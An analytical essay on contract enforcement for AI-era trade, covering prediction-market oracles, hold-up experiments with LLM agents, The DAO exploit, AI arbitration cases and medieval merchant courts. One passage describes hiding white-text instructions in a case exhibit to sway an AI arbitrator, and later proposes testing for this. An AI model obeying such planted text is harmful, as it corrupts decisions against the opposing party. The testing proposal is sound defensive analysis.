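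Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong pay a bond to have it checked by a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of dishonest voters. In their simulation with past Polymarket data, under the middle cost assumption, the reward needed to attract enough voters was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets their system accepted. That is cheap, but the system depends on a trusted reviewer, which people adopted blockchains partly to avoid. Polymarket already overrules UMA on rare occasions. It is also introducing a system that can use automated data feeds as well as UMA, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). Data feeds should be able to settle markets on prices and sports scores, but not disputes about what a peace agreement means.

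### When the contract doesn't cover what happened

An honest oracle with perfect information can still be unable to answer. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran stalled because traders disagreed over whether the parties' interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) argued that since no contract can cover everything, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore (1988) studied how the parties renegotiate once they learn what has happened.

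Suppose a storm closes Rotterdam and the coffee arrives a day late. The program refunds the full $10,000, even though the importer has coffee she can sell. A court might excuse the delay or reduce the price slightly. The two sides could renegotiate, but the importer can demand a large discount because the existing contract gives her a full refund. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes the general point that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one.

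Flexible contracts also have a drawback, the hold-up problem. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who can spend $8,000 adapting a machine to one customer's needs. The adaptation raises the machine's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants the machine. The customer can see whether the supplier has adapted it, but no court could verify this, so the price can't depend on it. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000, and the supplier will accept because the alternative is nothing. A supplier who expects this won't adapt the machine, and the two lose a net gain of $4,000.

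An option to buy at $15,000 solves the problem, as long as the customer can't offer a different price later. She will pay $15,000 for a machine worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000, so the supplier adapts the machine and makes $7,000. If she can make a new offer, she will offer $1,000 again.

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play both versions of the game. The sellers adapted the machine in all 288 games with the rigid option and in none with the renegotiable one. In an earlier experiment with people, 67% of pairs invested under the renegotiable option, compared with 42% without a contract. AI agents may therefore need rigid contracts in some cases where people manage without them. Each game was a single deal with no future business to protect, so a low offer was more tempting than it would be between regular trading partners.

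The rigid option in the experiment ruled out any later sale if the customer didn't use it. A smart contract can lock the option's terms, but it can't enforce that ban, because the two companies can sign another contract elsewhere. The ten developers had the same difficulty with their test centre, because nine of them could always write a new agreement after the tenth refused to sign.

AI could make contracts either more or less complete, because it can reduce the cost of both drafting clauses and resolving disputes. *AI and the law* (2024) models people as weighing the cost of a more detailed contract now against the cost of disputes later. Suppose a clause about storms costs $50 to draft and has a 1% chance of preventing a $2,000 dispute. It saves $20 on average, so the parties leave it out. If AI can draft it for $1, they include it. But if AI also cuts the cost of the dispute to $50, the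 clause saves only 50 cents on average, and they leave it out again.

AI may also have trouble spotting which clauses need more work. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events in the world rather than from the wording.

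The coffee contract could instead let an AI decide whether a delay was excusable. This would handle the storm sensibly, but the two sides would then depend on the AI's judgement and on whoever chose and ran it. The AI would act as an arbitrator, and the smart contract would only carry out its decision.

### The DAO

People can also override a smart contract after it has run exactly as coded. In spring 2016, thousands of investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

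The code mistakenly sent an investor's withdrawal before reducing her balance. On 17 June, an attacker used a second program that asked for another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, before The DAO had updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that the money was a legitimate reward because the code had allowed the withdrawals.

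Another of The DAO's rules stopped the attacker from moving the ether for about four weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that transferred the ether to a program where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted this version on 20 July. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite a blockchain's record and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

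A smart contract therefore holds only as long as enough people keep running the software it depends on. Most people regarded the withdrawals as theft and probably welcomed the reversal. But a developer about to forfeit a $4 billion deposit would also campaign for a reversal, or ask a court to order its rival to repay the money. Small users have much less chance of success. The DAO held around 14% of all ether, and its investors got their money back, while the Polymarket traders who had correctly bet against a mineral deal did not.

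## AI arbitrators and the courts that enforce awards

An AI can also decide a dispute when nobody has put money into a smart contract beforehand. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner needs a court to enforce the decision. Courts already enforce decisions by private human arbitrators, but it is less clear that they will enforce one that software made or drafted.

### How an award gets its force

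In arbitration, the parties agree, usually in a clause of their original contract, that a private person will settle any dispute instead of a judge. The arbitrator considers both sides' cases and issues an award, the binding decision that ends the arbitration. The arbitrator can't seize the loser's assets, so if the loser doesn't pay, the winner asks a court to confirm the award and can then collect the money as if a judge had ordered the payment.

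The Federal Arbitration Act requires US courts to confirm an award unless one of a few grounds for cancelling or correcting it applies. The New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined, does something similar across borders. For example, a Korean shipbuilder that wins an award in London can collect from a customer's bank account in Brazil without arguing the case again.

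Judges don't ask whether the arbitrator was right. They look mainly at how she reached the decision, and Article V of the convention lists the grounds on which they can refuse to enforce it. Four of these matter most for AI:

| Article | Ground for refusal | How it could arise with AI |
|---|---|---|
| V(1)(b) | A party couldn't present its case | The software ignored half of the exhibits |
| V(1)(d) | The tribunal or procedure wasn't what the parties agreed or, if they agreed nothing, what the law of the place of arbitration required | The parties chose a retired judge, but a language model decided |
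| V(1)(e) | A court in the country where the arbitration took place has set the award aside | That country requires a human arbitrator |
| V(2)(b) | Enforcement would violate the enforcing country's public policy | Its courts consider automated justice unacceptable |

Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention lets companies that expected a human arbitrator object to a decision by software, but it supports the award if they agreed to software.

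An award can be expensive to collect even when the arbitration is cheap. A designer might pay £5 for a ruling that a client owes her £2,000 on an unpaid invoice. If collecting through a court would cost her £600 that she couldn't recover, she would be left with £1,400, so she would do better to accept an offer of £1,500 from the client. Many losing parties pay voluntarily because they expect a court to enforce the award. If courts began to reject AI awards, that expectation would weaken, even in disputes that never reached a judge.

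### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The most important test so far comes from an established institution, the American Arbitration Association. The association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that parties could start using its AI arbitrator, which handles two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

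Suppose a roofer claims that a contractor owes her $60,000, and the contractor replies that the roof leaks. The process works roughly like this:

1. Both sides agree to use the AI Arbitrator. If either refuses, the association handles the case in the ordinary way.
2. The roofer files her claim and pays $2,500. The contractor has ten business days to answer, and pays another $2,500 if he makes a counterclaim. The roofer's submission, the contractor's response and the roofer's reply then follow at ten-day intervals.
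3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties correct any mistakes.
4. The association assigns a human arbitrator, and either side can object to her.
5. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. Both sides comment on it.
6. The arbitrator edits the list of issues. The AI analyses each one, and she can give it feedback.
7. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before she issues it.

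The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* web page.

The association claims that the tool cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25% compared with other documents-only arbitrations, which are already among the cheaper kinds. It calls these results early and doesn't say how many cases they cover. The time saving may be smaller than the cost saving because the parties' answer and submissions alone take about six weeks. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* suggests that lower costs could also stop people from dropping good claims or settling them on poor terms.

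The human arbitrator makes the award much safer in court, but only if she really decides the case. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply she must review the submissions and the draft. The $2,500 fee covers her pay and the association's administration. If administration takes $1,000 and she charges $500 an hour, she has three hours, which might be enough to check a decision about a leaking roof but is hardly enough to read several hundred pages of exhibits. If she reads only the AI's summaries, she is checking its draft against its own account of the evidence. The contractor would probably notice if a summary left out his photographs of the leak, but he cannot correct the reasoning that follows.

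The association plans to add higher-value claims, and eventually cross-border cases and disputes with more than two parties. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) expected the tool to handle other kinds of dispute later in 2026, though the association considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts.

A related product, the Resolution Simulator, gives one party a non-binding prediction before any case begins, which could help people settle. If the roofer expects to win $55,000 and the contractor expects to pay $10,000, predictions of around $35,000 might bring their expectations closer. But each would enter only their own account of the dispute, so the predictions could still be far apart.

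Parties could also use the simulator to manipulate the outcome. The American Arbitration Association (2026) says the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, so the roofer could try ten versions of her submission and file whichever did best. Lawyers already rehearse their arguments, but usually not in front of the judge who will decide the case.

### An award with invented authorities

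In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* after concluding that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to AI.

Osman, a residential care company, claimed about C$1.2 million for 23 months in which it said it had made beds available without being paid. The health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman had 90 days to give written notice of its disagreement, but its trade association, ARIHQ, did not send the notice until August 2024. The arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

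Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day limit illegally shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for such claims. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because an arbitrator's legal error isn't a ground for setting aside an award, and because Quebec's appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

Their other argument was that the arbitrator had used AI to write the award. Sheehan accepted that the use of AI is not itself a ground for annulment in Quebec's code. But the code, like Article V(1)(d), lets a court annul an award when the arbitration didn't follow the agreed procedure. The departure has to be significant, and the judge must weigh its nature and its effects on the integrity of the process and on the award.

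The arbitrator had relied on five authorities for his own legal reasoning: an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four didn't exist. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. No expert testified that AI had written anything, but Sheehan inferred, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. The parties had chosen a particular person and were entitled to that person's decision. Sheehan ordered them to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

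The ruling is narrower than *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) suggests when it reports that the court overturned the award for "excessive reliance on AI". Sheehan wrote that an award with some false references, or one that an arbitrator drafted with AI's help, need not be overturned. Minor use of AI, or use on a less important point, could lead to a different result. He also accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants and clerks, as long as the arbitrators remain responsible for the reasons.

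The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been right, since the appeal court had upheld a similar clause. If he had reached the wrong conclusion through his own reasoning, the award would probably have survived. So a court may set aside an AI's award even when it is correct if the parties were promised a human decision, and may enforce a mistaken one if they agreed to accept the AI's mistakes.

Parties in the American Arbitration Association's process agree to an AI draft, so the draft alone doesn't depart from their agreement. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading the case would depart from that agreement, because the association promises that a human decides. But this would be difficult to prove when the parties can't compare the draft with the final award. In Quebec, the invented cases exposed the arbitrator, but a model that cited only real cases would leave much less evidence.

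Some of Sheehan's general worries about AI don't apply well to current systems. He describes software as following programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which isn't how language models work. He also writes that an AI tool absorbs whatever users enter and may reveal it to others, but that depends on the tool and its contract terms. His concern about public trust is stronger, because people may reject even an accurate decision if a machine made it.

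### A challenge that ended on jurisdiction

In a better-known American case, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the District Court for the Southern District of California did not settle any question about AI. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, a platform owned by Valve, and claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had cost him $3,266.72. An arbitrator heard his claim alongside 22 other people's and rejected it in January 2025.

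LaPaglia asked the court to cancel the award, saying that he hadn't agreed to the joint hearing, that the arbitrator had refused to hear relevant evidence, and that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, summarises the evidence for the last claim. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award over the holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments. He had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip. The award also contained facts about companies such as Roblox that LaPaglia said weren't in the record.

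LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the award, and the response was that it likely had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) treated the claim as weak, partly because it relied on this response. Language models are unreliable at recognising AI-written text. The award's unsupported facts were better evidence of AI use, though people also add things they happen to know.

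The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't itself give federal courts the power to hear these cases. LaPaglia and Valve were from different states, but that is enough only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The arbitrator had awarded LaPaglia nothing, and he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. The court therefore never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

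Cheap AI arbitration should appeal most to people with small claims, and the $75,000 threshold for diversity jurisdiction will keep many of their challenges out of federal court. State courts may therefore decide much of the American law on AI awards, and that law may differ from state to state.

### Rules against delegating the decision

Arbitration institutions have issued guidelines on AI without waiting for the courts. Mayer Brown (2025) lists guidelines from six organisations, including the American Arbitration Association, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators in London, and institutions in Stockholm, Vienna and China. Under SVAMC's 2024 guidelines, arbitrators should not delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool. Under the Chartered Institute's 2025 guideline, they may use AI but should not give up their decision-making powers, and they are responsible for the whole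 award. Sheehan quotes a similar rule for Canadian judges, who may not delegate a decision to an assistant or a computer program.

These guidelines aren't law. They have the most force when the parties write them into their agreement, because an arbitrator who then ignores them departs from the agreed procedure.

The line between assistance and delegation is also unclear. An arbitrator who asks AI to put exhibits in date order has delegated nothing important, while one who asks it which side should win and then signs the answer has delegated the decision. An arbitrator who receives a persuasive draft before forming her own view falls between the two. Sheehan cites an appeal court's observation that a judge may discover a first impression is wrong only when trying to write down the reasons. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may miss that chance to catch a mistake.

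The arbitrator could write a short provisional decision before opening the AI's draft, then explain any change of mind. This would take perhaps an hour and leave a record that she had thought about the case herself.

### Awards with no human arbitrator

LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge?* (2025) describes Arbitrus, which the start-up Fortuna Arbitration launched in February 2025 as a full replacement for human arbitrators. The company claims it can cut the average cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to $10,000 and decide a case within 72 hours. That price could make a $70,000 dispute worth pursuing, but it is still far too high for an unpaid £2,000 invoice.

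*Don't Kill the Baby* (2024) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act lets parties design their own procedure, so courts should accept awards from an AI arbitrator if both sides consented to it. An AI could be cheaper and more consistent than a person. Parties can already choose an arbitrator with no legal training, so it seems odd to forbid them to choose capable software.

This argument is persuasive for two companies that negotiate the clause and understand the risks, but much less so for consumers, who rarely read what they agree to. LaPaglia's arbitration clause, for example, was in Steam's subscriber agreement. If a platform put an automated arbitrator in its standard terms, users would technically consent, but few would have made a real choice. The American Arbitration Association avoids much of this problem by asking both sides to opt in.

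Consent may also not be enough under national law. French law on domestic arbitration and Dutch arbitration law both require an arbitrator to be a natural person. If two companies held an automated arbitration in the Netherlands, a Dutch court could set the award aside, and courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it under Article V(1)(e). The companies would do better to choose a country whose law doesn't explicitly require a human arbitrator, though a judge there might still decide that "arbitrator" means a person.

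Due process is another difficulty. A party can ask a human arbitrator about her past clients and object to any conflict of interest. With an AI arbitrator, the party would need to know who built the model, what they trained it on and who pays them. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* describes questions about transparency, independence and bias as largely unresolved, even for the association's supervised tool. Bias is also more serious in a popular model, because one that unfairly favours contractors could affect thousands of cases, while a human arbitrator with the same tendency may affect a few dozen.

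Two companies could agree in their contract to pay whatever the software decides, without calling the decision an "award". The winner could then sue the loser for breach of contract, much as people already enforce the decisions of experts they appoint to value a house or a business. This might work well within one country, but the winner would lose the New York Convention's easier route to collecting abroad. If the money were already on deposit, the winner would not need to collect it from the loser.

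### How well language models judge

Fortuna's founders tested Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no invented authorities and two sources that didn't support the point they were cited for. The founders graded their own product, and hypothetical disputes usually come with a tidy set of facts, whereas real parties leave things out, contradict each other and sometimes lie.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, whereas the judges responded to sympathy. The researchers could not get GPT-4o to behave more like the judges by changing its instructions.

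A company in a contract dispute might prefer the model's approach, but a tenant facing eviction after a family death might not. The experiment tested a model from 2024 and didn't determine which approach is correct.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) cast doubt on consistency as one of AI's supposed advantages. They wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking which side should win. Leading models at the time sometimes picked different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even with settings adjusted to minimise randomness.

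Repeating the decision can reduce this problem. Suppose a model picks its usual winner in a close case 90% of the time. If the case is decided by the majority of three independent runs, that party wins about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). But repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as a tendency to favour whichever side files first, because the runs will mostly repeat the same error.

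Planted text may be more dangerous than random variation. The roofer could hide an instruction in white letters on page 80 of an exhibit, telling the AI to treat the leak as minor. A similar trick got negotiating agents to reveal what they would offer. Software can search for hidden text, and the contractor can check the roofer's exhibits. But ordinary-looking sentences can also influence a model, and removing all of them would remove the roofer's argument.

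The American Arbitration Association is well placed to measure these risks. It could take a few hundred past cases that it hadn't used for training, and ask the AI and a second human arbitrator to decide each one without seeing the original award. If the second arbitrator picked the same winner as the original arbitrator in 80% of cases, it would be unreasonable to demand 95% agreement from the AI. Researchers could then swap the order of the submissions, rewrite one side's argument more skilfully or plant instructions to the AI in an exhibit, and count how often its decision changed. They should also count how often the human reviewer caught the change.

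## Merchant law and private commercial courts

An arbitration award, whether a person or an AI wrote it, is worth more when a court will enforce it. Traders could also try to do without courts by refusing to deal with anyone who ignores an award. People who think this would work often point to the Middle Ages, when merchants supposedly ran their own legal system, the *lex mercatoria* or law merchant.

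Benson (2010) defends the view that the law merchant was customary law that merchants made, judged and enforced privately. He claims that it governed almost all commerce in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century. Sachs (2006), in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace*, notes that advocates of corporate self-regulation now treat global companies as those merchants' successors and urge them to write their own law. AI agents that trade across borders would be obvious candidates for a similar system.

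### A judge without police

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked why a merchant would obey a judge who couldn't seize his goods. To answer this, they modelled each deal as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides are honest, each earns 1. Someone who cheats an honest partner earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the partner loses *b*. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

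The figures below follow one of the paper's sample cases, with 1 standing for $1,000, *a* equal to 3 and *b* set at 2.

| | B is honest | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | Each earns $1,000 | A loses $2,000, B earns $3,000 |
| **A cheats** | A earns $3,000, B loses $2,000 | Neither earns anything |

No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can see what happened in other people's deals. Without some institution, everyone would therefore cheat. The judge changes this by keeping a list of people who owe damages:

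1. **Query.** Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge $500 to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. **Trade.** If both have queried and neither has an unpaid judgment, they deal honestly. Otherwise they don't do business.
3. **Complaint.** A trader whose partner cheats can complain at a cost of $1,000, but only if she queried first.
4. **Judgment.** The judge finds out what happened, without error, and awards damages.
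5. **Payment.** The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. **Record.** If he refuses, the judge keeps the unpaid judgment on record permanently.

The third rule gives traders a selfish reason to check their partners. A trader who skipped the query would save $500, but her partner would cheat her because she would have no remedy.

Let *Q* be the cost of a query, *C* the cost of a complaint and *J* the damages. Paying damages costs the loser *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* because he might have to sell land or goods cheaply to raise the money. As before, *d* is the present value of a dollar from the next round, here the next deal. Everyone stays honest if

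(1 − *Q*)·*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of *a* − 1 and *f*(*C*)

A cheat will pay damages only if they cost him no more than the value of his future trade. The damages must also cost him at least the *a* − 1 he gained by cheating, and they must cover the victim's cost of making a complaint, or she won't make one.

If *d* is 0.8, future trade is worth $500 × 0.8/0.2, or $2,000. Damages that cost the cheat $2,000 therefore cancel his gain and are also the most he would pay to keep trading. The sample case assumes that half the value is lost in the transfer, so the victim receives $1,000, which equals the cost of her complaint. If *d* were any lower, he would keep his $3,000 and never return.

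Nobody cheats as long as the condition holds, so nobody pays for complaints or damages. The only running cost is the query, which takes half of each trader's $1,000 profit.

### Which costs AI would lower

AI could search the records and investigate complaints far more cheaply than a medieval judge. Suppose it cuts the cost of a query and of a complaint to $10 each. The table shows how much each trader keeps and the lowest value of *d* at which the system still works.

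| | Query $500, complaint $1,000 | Query and complaint $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Profit kept from each deal | $500 | $990 |
| Lowest *d* with an honest judge | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Lowest *d* if the judge may extort bribes | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Traders keep almost twice as much, but they still have to be fairly patient. Cheating earns three times as much as honesty in this example, so even if the court were free, *d* would have to be at least (*a* − 1)/*a*, or two thirds. If cheating earned a hundred times as much, *d* would have to be at least 0.99.

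AI could make traders effectively more patient by letting them deal more often. If a dollar next year is worth 67 cents today, a dollar next month is worth about 97 cents. But an agent that usually makes one deal at a time could sign a hundred contracts in an hour and cheat on all of them before the first victim complained. It would gain an extra $200,000 and risk only its usual future trade. The judge would therefore have to limit how many unfinished contracts each trader could have.

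Making it cheap to complain also encourages false complaints. If a false complaint costs $10 and has a 2% chance of winning $1,000, it makes an average profit of $10. Milgrom and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the judge never makes a mistake.

Based on the model, private courts might become more attractive partly because state enforcement would save traders less money. Milgrom and colleagues think states eventually took over because they could seize property or jail debtors, so traders no longer had to pay to check each other's records. Skipping those checks saves each trader up to $500 a deal in the first column but only $10 in the second.

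### A judge who takes bribes

A judge who controls everyone's reputation can abuse that power. Milgrom and colleagues consider one who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless a trader pays him. In their solution, traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand in every later deal. A trader therefore refuses, skips the query and loses one deal, while the judge loses his fee and gains nothing. This works if

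*a* ≤ *Q* + (1 − *Q*)·*d*/(1 − *d*)

Otherwise the trader would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat his next partner and leave. This extra temptation is why traders must be more patient in the last row of the table.

They found it harder to stop a judge from taking a bribe to hide a real unpaid judgment. When queries are cheap, a cheat whose record looks clean could make up to $2,990 from his next victim and share it with the judge. The judge would honestly earn at most $20 from that deal, $10 from each side. A judge who charges very little therefore has less reason to stay honest, unless he hears so many cases that losing them all would cost him more than the bribes bring in.

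### What historians found at the fairs

The model draws on the Champagne fairs in France, which were the centre of European trade for much of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often sold from samples and promised to deliver the rest later, which gave them opportunities to cheat. According to Milgrom and colleagues, merchants needed to be in good standing to enter the fairs, and this requirement served the same purpose as a query in the model.

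Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and one of the public institutions was a dedicated court.

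The 1990 paper is more compatible with this objection than its reputation suggests. It allows that the judge might be a local official, suggests that the local lord could appoint the judges and tax the merchants' transactions, and mentions that the fair imprisoned cheats. A public court can keep a list of debtors as well as a private one, so the mechanism doesn't require a private court. But if a court could also jail debtors, we can't tell from the fairs' success whether exclusion alone would have been enough.

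The evidence from England is similar. *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs, 2002) examined who held authority over the court at Ramsey Abbey's large fair. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (Sachs, 2012) found that merchants often sued in such courts, local tribunals that heard all kinds of case. The courts kept formal procedures and traditional methods of proof, whereas the law merchant was supposed to be quick and informal. Traders who could have set up private courts evidently often preferred existing authorities.

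Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that medieval commerce left little room for a special merchant law and that merchants had little need of one, partly because local governments protected their rights. Historians also doubt that a single set of customs could have spread across Europe. The rules that did spread came mostly from contracts and statutes, while customs tended to change as they moved from town to town. Trade continued anyway because visitors could rely on local intermediaries. For example, a Florentine buying wool in Bruges could use a broker who knew the city's customs.

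Defenders of the model can reply that it doesn't depend on any one fair. Milgrom and colleagues call it a stylisation, "not set in a particular locality at a particular date". Almendares (2025) reviews their paper as a classic of law and economics in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, and acknowledges the doubts about the history. Benson adds that similar arrangements support underground trade, where the state is unlikely to enforce contracts. His point is a good answer to anyone who thinks private enforcement is impossible, but it doesn't support the claim that merchants once governed nearly all of Europe's commerce this way. The historians have a much stronger case on that question.

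### The Maghribi traders

The strongest medieval case for private enforcement comes from the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could steal them or lie about the sale price. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argues that the merchants formed a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one member would lose the business of the others too. He contrasts them with the Genoese of the twelfth century, who relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with his agent.

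The evidence on the Maghribi traders comes mainly from papers left in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. One trader, Abūn ben Sadaqa, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, and wrote that nobody would go into business with him. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, interprets this as collective punishment by people Abūn had never harmed.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject Greif's whole account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In Abūn's case, they say the accusation was made in court. Greif replies that *majlis*, the word translated as "court", could mean any place where people gathered.

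Greif also counted four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts in the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cite, and found that one case appears 13 times in 16 footnotes. His *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) had already complained that many of their legal examples weren't about trade. According to his *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, they first called the legal system the main method of enforcement, but four years later said that the evidence was too thin to compare its importance with that of reputation.

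That later position is close to Greif's. He accepts that the Maghribis used courts, which registered agreements and made misconduct public, and claims only that reputation mattered more. Four disputes are weak evidence that courts were the main means of enforcement. But the threat of a lawsuit can keep an agent honest without leaving any record, and Muslim courts presumably didn't keep their records in the synagogue where the letters were found. The letters make it likely that reputation did much to keep agents honest, but they can't show that it would have been enough on its own.

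Abūn's case also shows that reputation can harm someone who may be innocent. Jessica Goldberg, a historian whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network.

### Diamonds and cotton

Modern trades provide better evidence, because researchers can read their rules and question their members. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members then handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers could make a binding contract with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche", a wish for luck and blessing.

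Every member agrees to take trade disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators. A member who goes to court instead risks a fine or expulsion. The club keeps a judgment secret if the loser pays promptly, which protects his reputation. This is close to the model, in which a query reveals only unpaid judgments. Expulsion would be a serious penalty because the club belongs to a federation of twenty diamond exchanges, and a member of one can trade at all of them. Each exchange must also enforce the others' awards as far as its national law allows.

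The club still relies on the state, though. A court will refuse to hear a member's lawsuit because his promise to arbitrate is legally binding. Bernstein also found that dealers were gradually adopting written contracts that courts could enforce.

*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) describes a private legal system that has lasted since the mid-1800s. Cotton arbitrators work quickly and cheaply and write reasoned opinions, and the losers usually pay promptly. Bernstein reports that merchants can punish someone mildly, by refusing to deal with them for a fixed period or passing on a little gossip, and then resume trading. Forgiveness is riskier under ordinary American commercial law, because a court may treat lateness as part of the deal if a merchant has accepted late deliveries twice without complaint. If the loser of a cotton arbitration refuses to pay, the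 winner can still ask a court to confirm the award, as with any other arbitration award.

Both systems have come under strain. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that diamond dealers have lost confidence in their arbitration along with their trust in each other. In cotton, Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* explains that textile production in developing countries grew faster than respect for contracts and arbitration awards, and also mentions the worst economic period in 25 years.

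The model would predict that some cotton mills break their contracts when prices fall. Suppose a new mill has agreed to buy a million pounds of cotton at $1 a pound, and the price falls to 50 cents. The mill would save $500,000 by breaking the contract and buying at the new price. An old mill might still honor the contract to protect decades of future business, but a new one that could buy from merchants outside the association has much less to lose.

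### AI agents that can change their names

These cases suggest that private enforcement by exclusion requires traders to deal repeatedly, learn who has cheated, value their membership more than the gain from a fraud, and find it hard to leave and start again. The table compares diamond dealers with two possible uses of AI.

| Condition | Diamond dealers | AI agents that shop for people | AI developers that agree to a pause |
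|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat dealing | Most spend years in the trade | Constant small deals | Perhaps only one decisive race |
| Shared information | The club passes on news and judges disputes | Records are cheap, but so are false complaints | Secret training may go unnoticed |
| Valuable membership | Access to most of the rough stones | Valuable only if most good sellers join | Valuable only if the others control something the cheat needs |
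| Costly exit | Fees, sponsors and personal liability | A new name may cost almost nothing | A large developer can hardly hide who it is |

Every trader in Milgrom and colleagues' model keeps the same identity permanently, so the model doesn't cover traders who cheat and then return under a new name. An AI agent could do this within an hour by abandoning its account and opening another with a clean record.

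Suppose a new identity costs *E*. An agent that has cheated will pay damages only if they are no more than *E*, and damages deter cheating only if they are at least *a* − 1, the gain from cheating. A new identity therefore has to cost at least *a* − 1, which is $2,000 in the example. If it costs $5, an agent could cheat in every deal and make $2,985 each time, after paying for the query and a new identity, instead of $990. Other traders would soon refuse to deal with newcomers, including honest ones.

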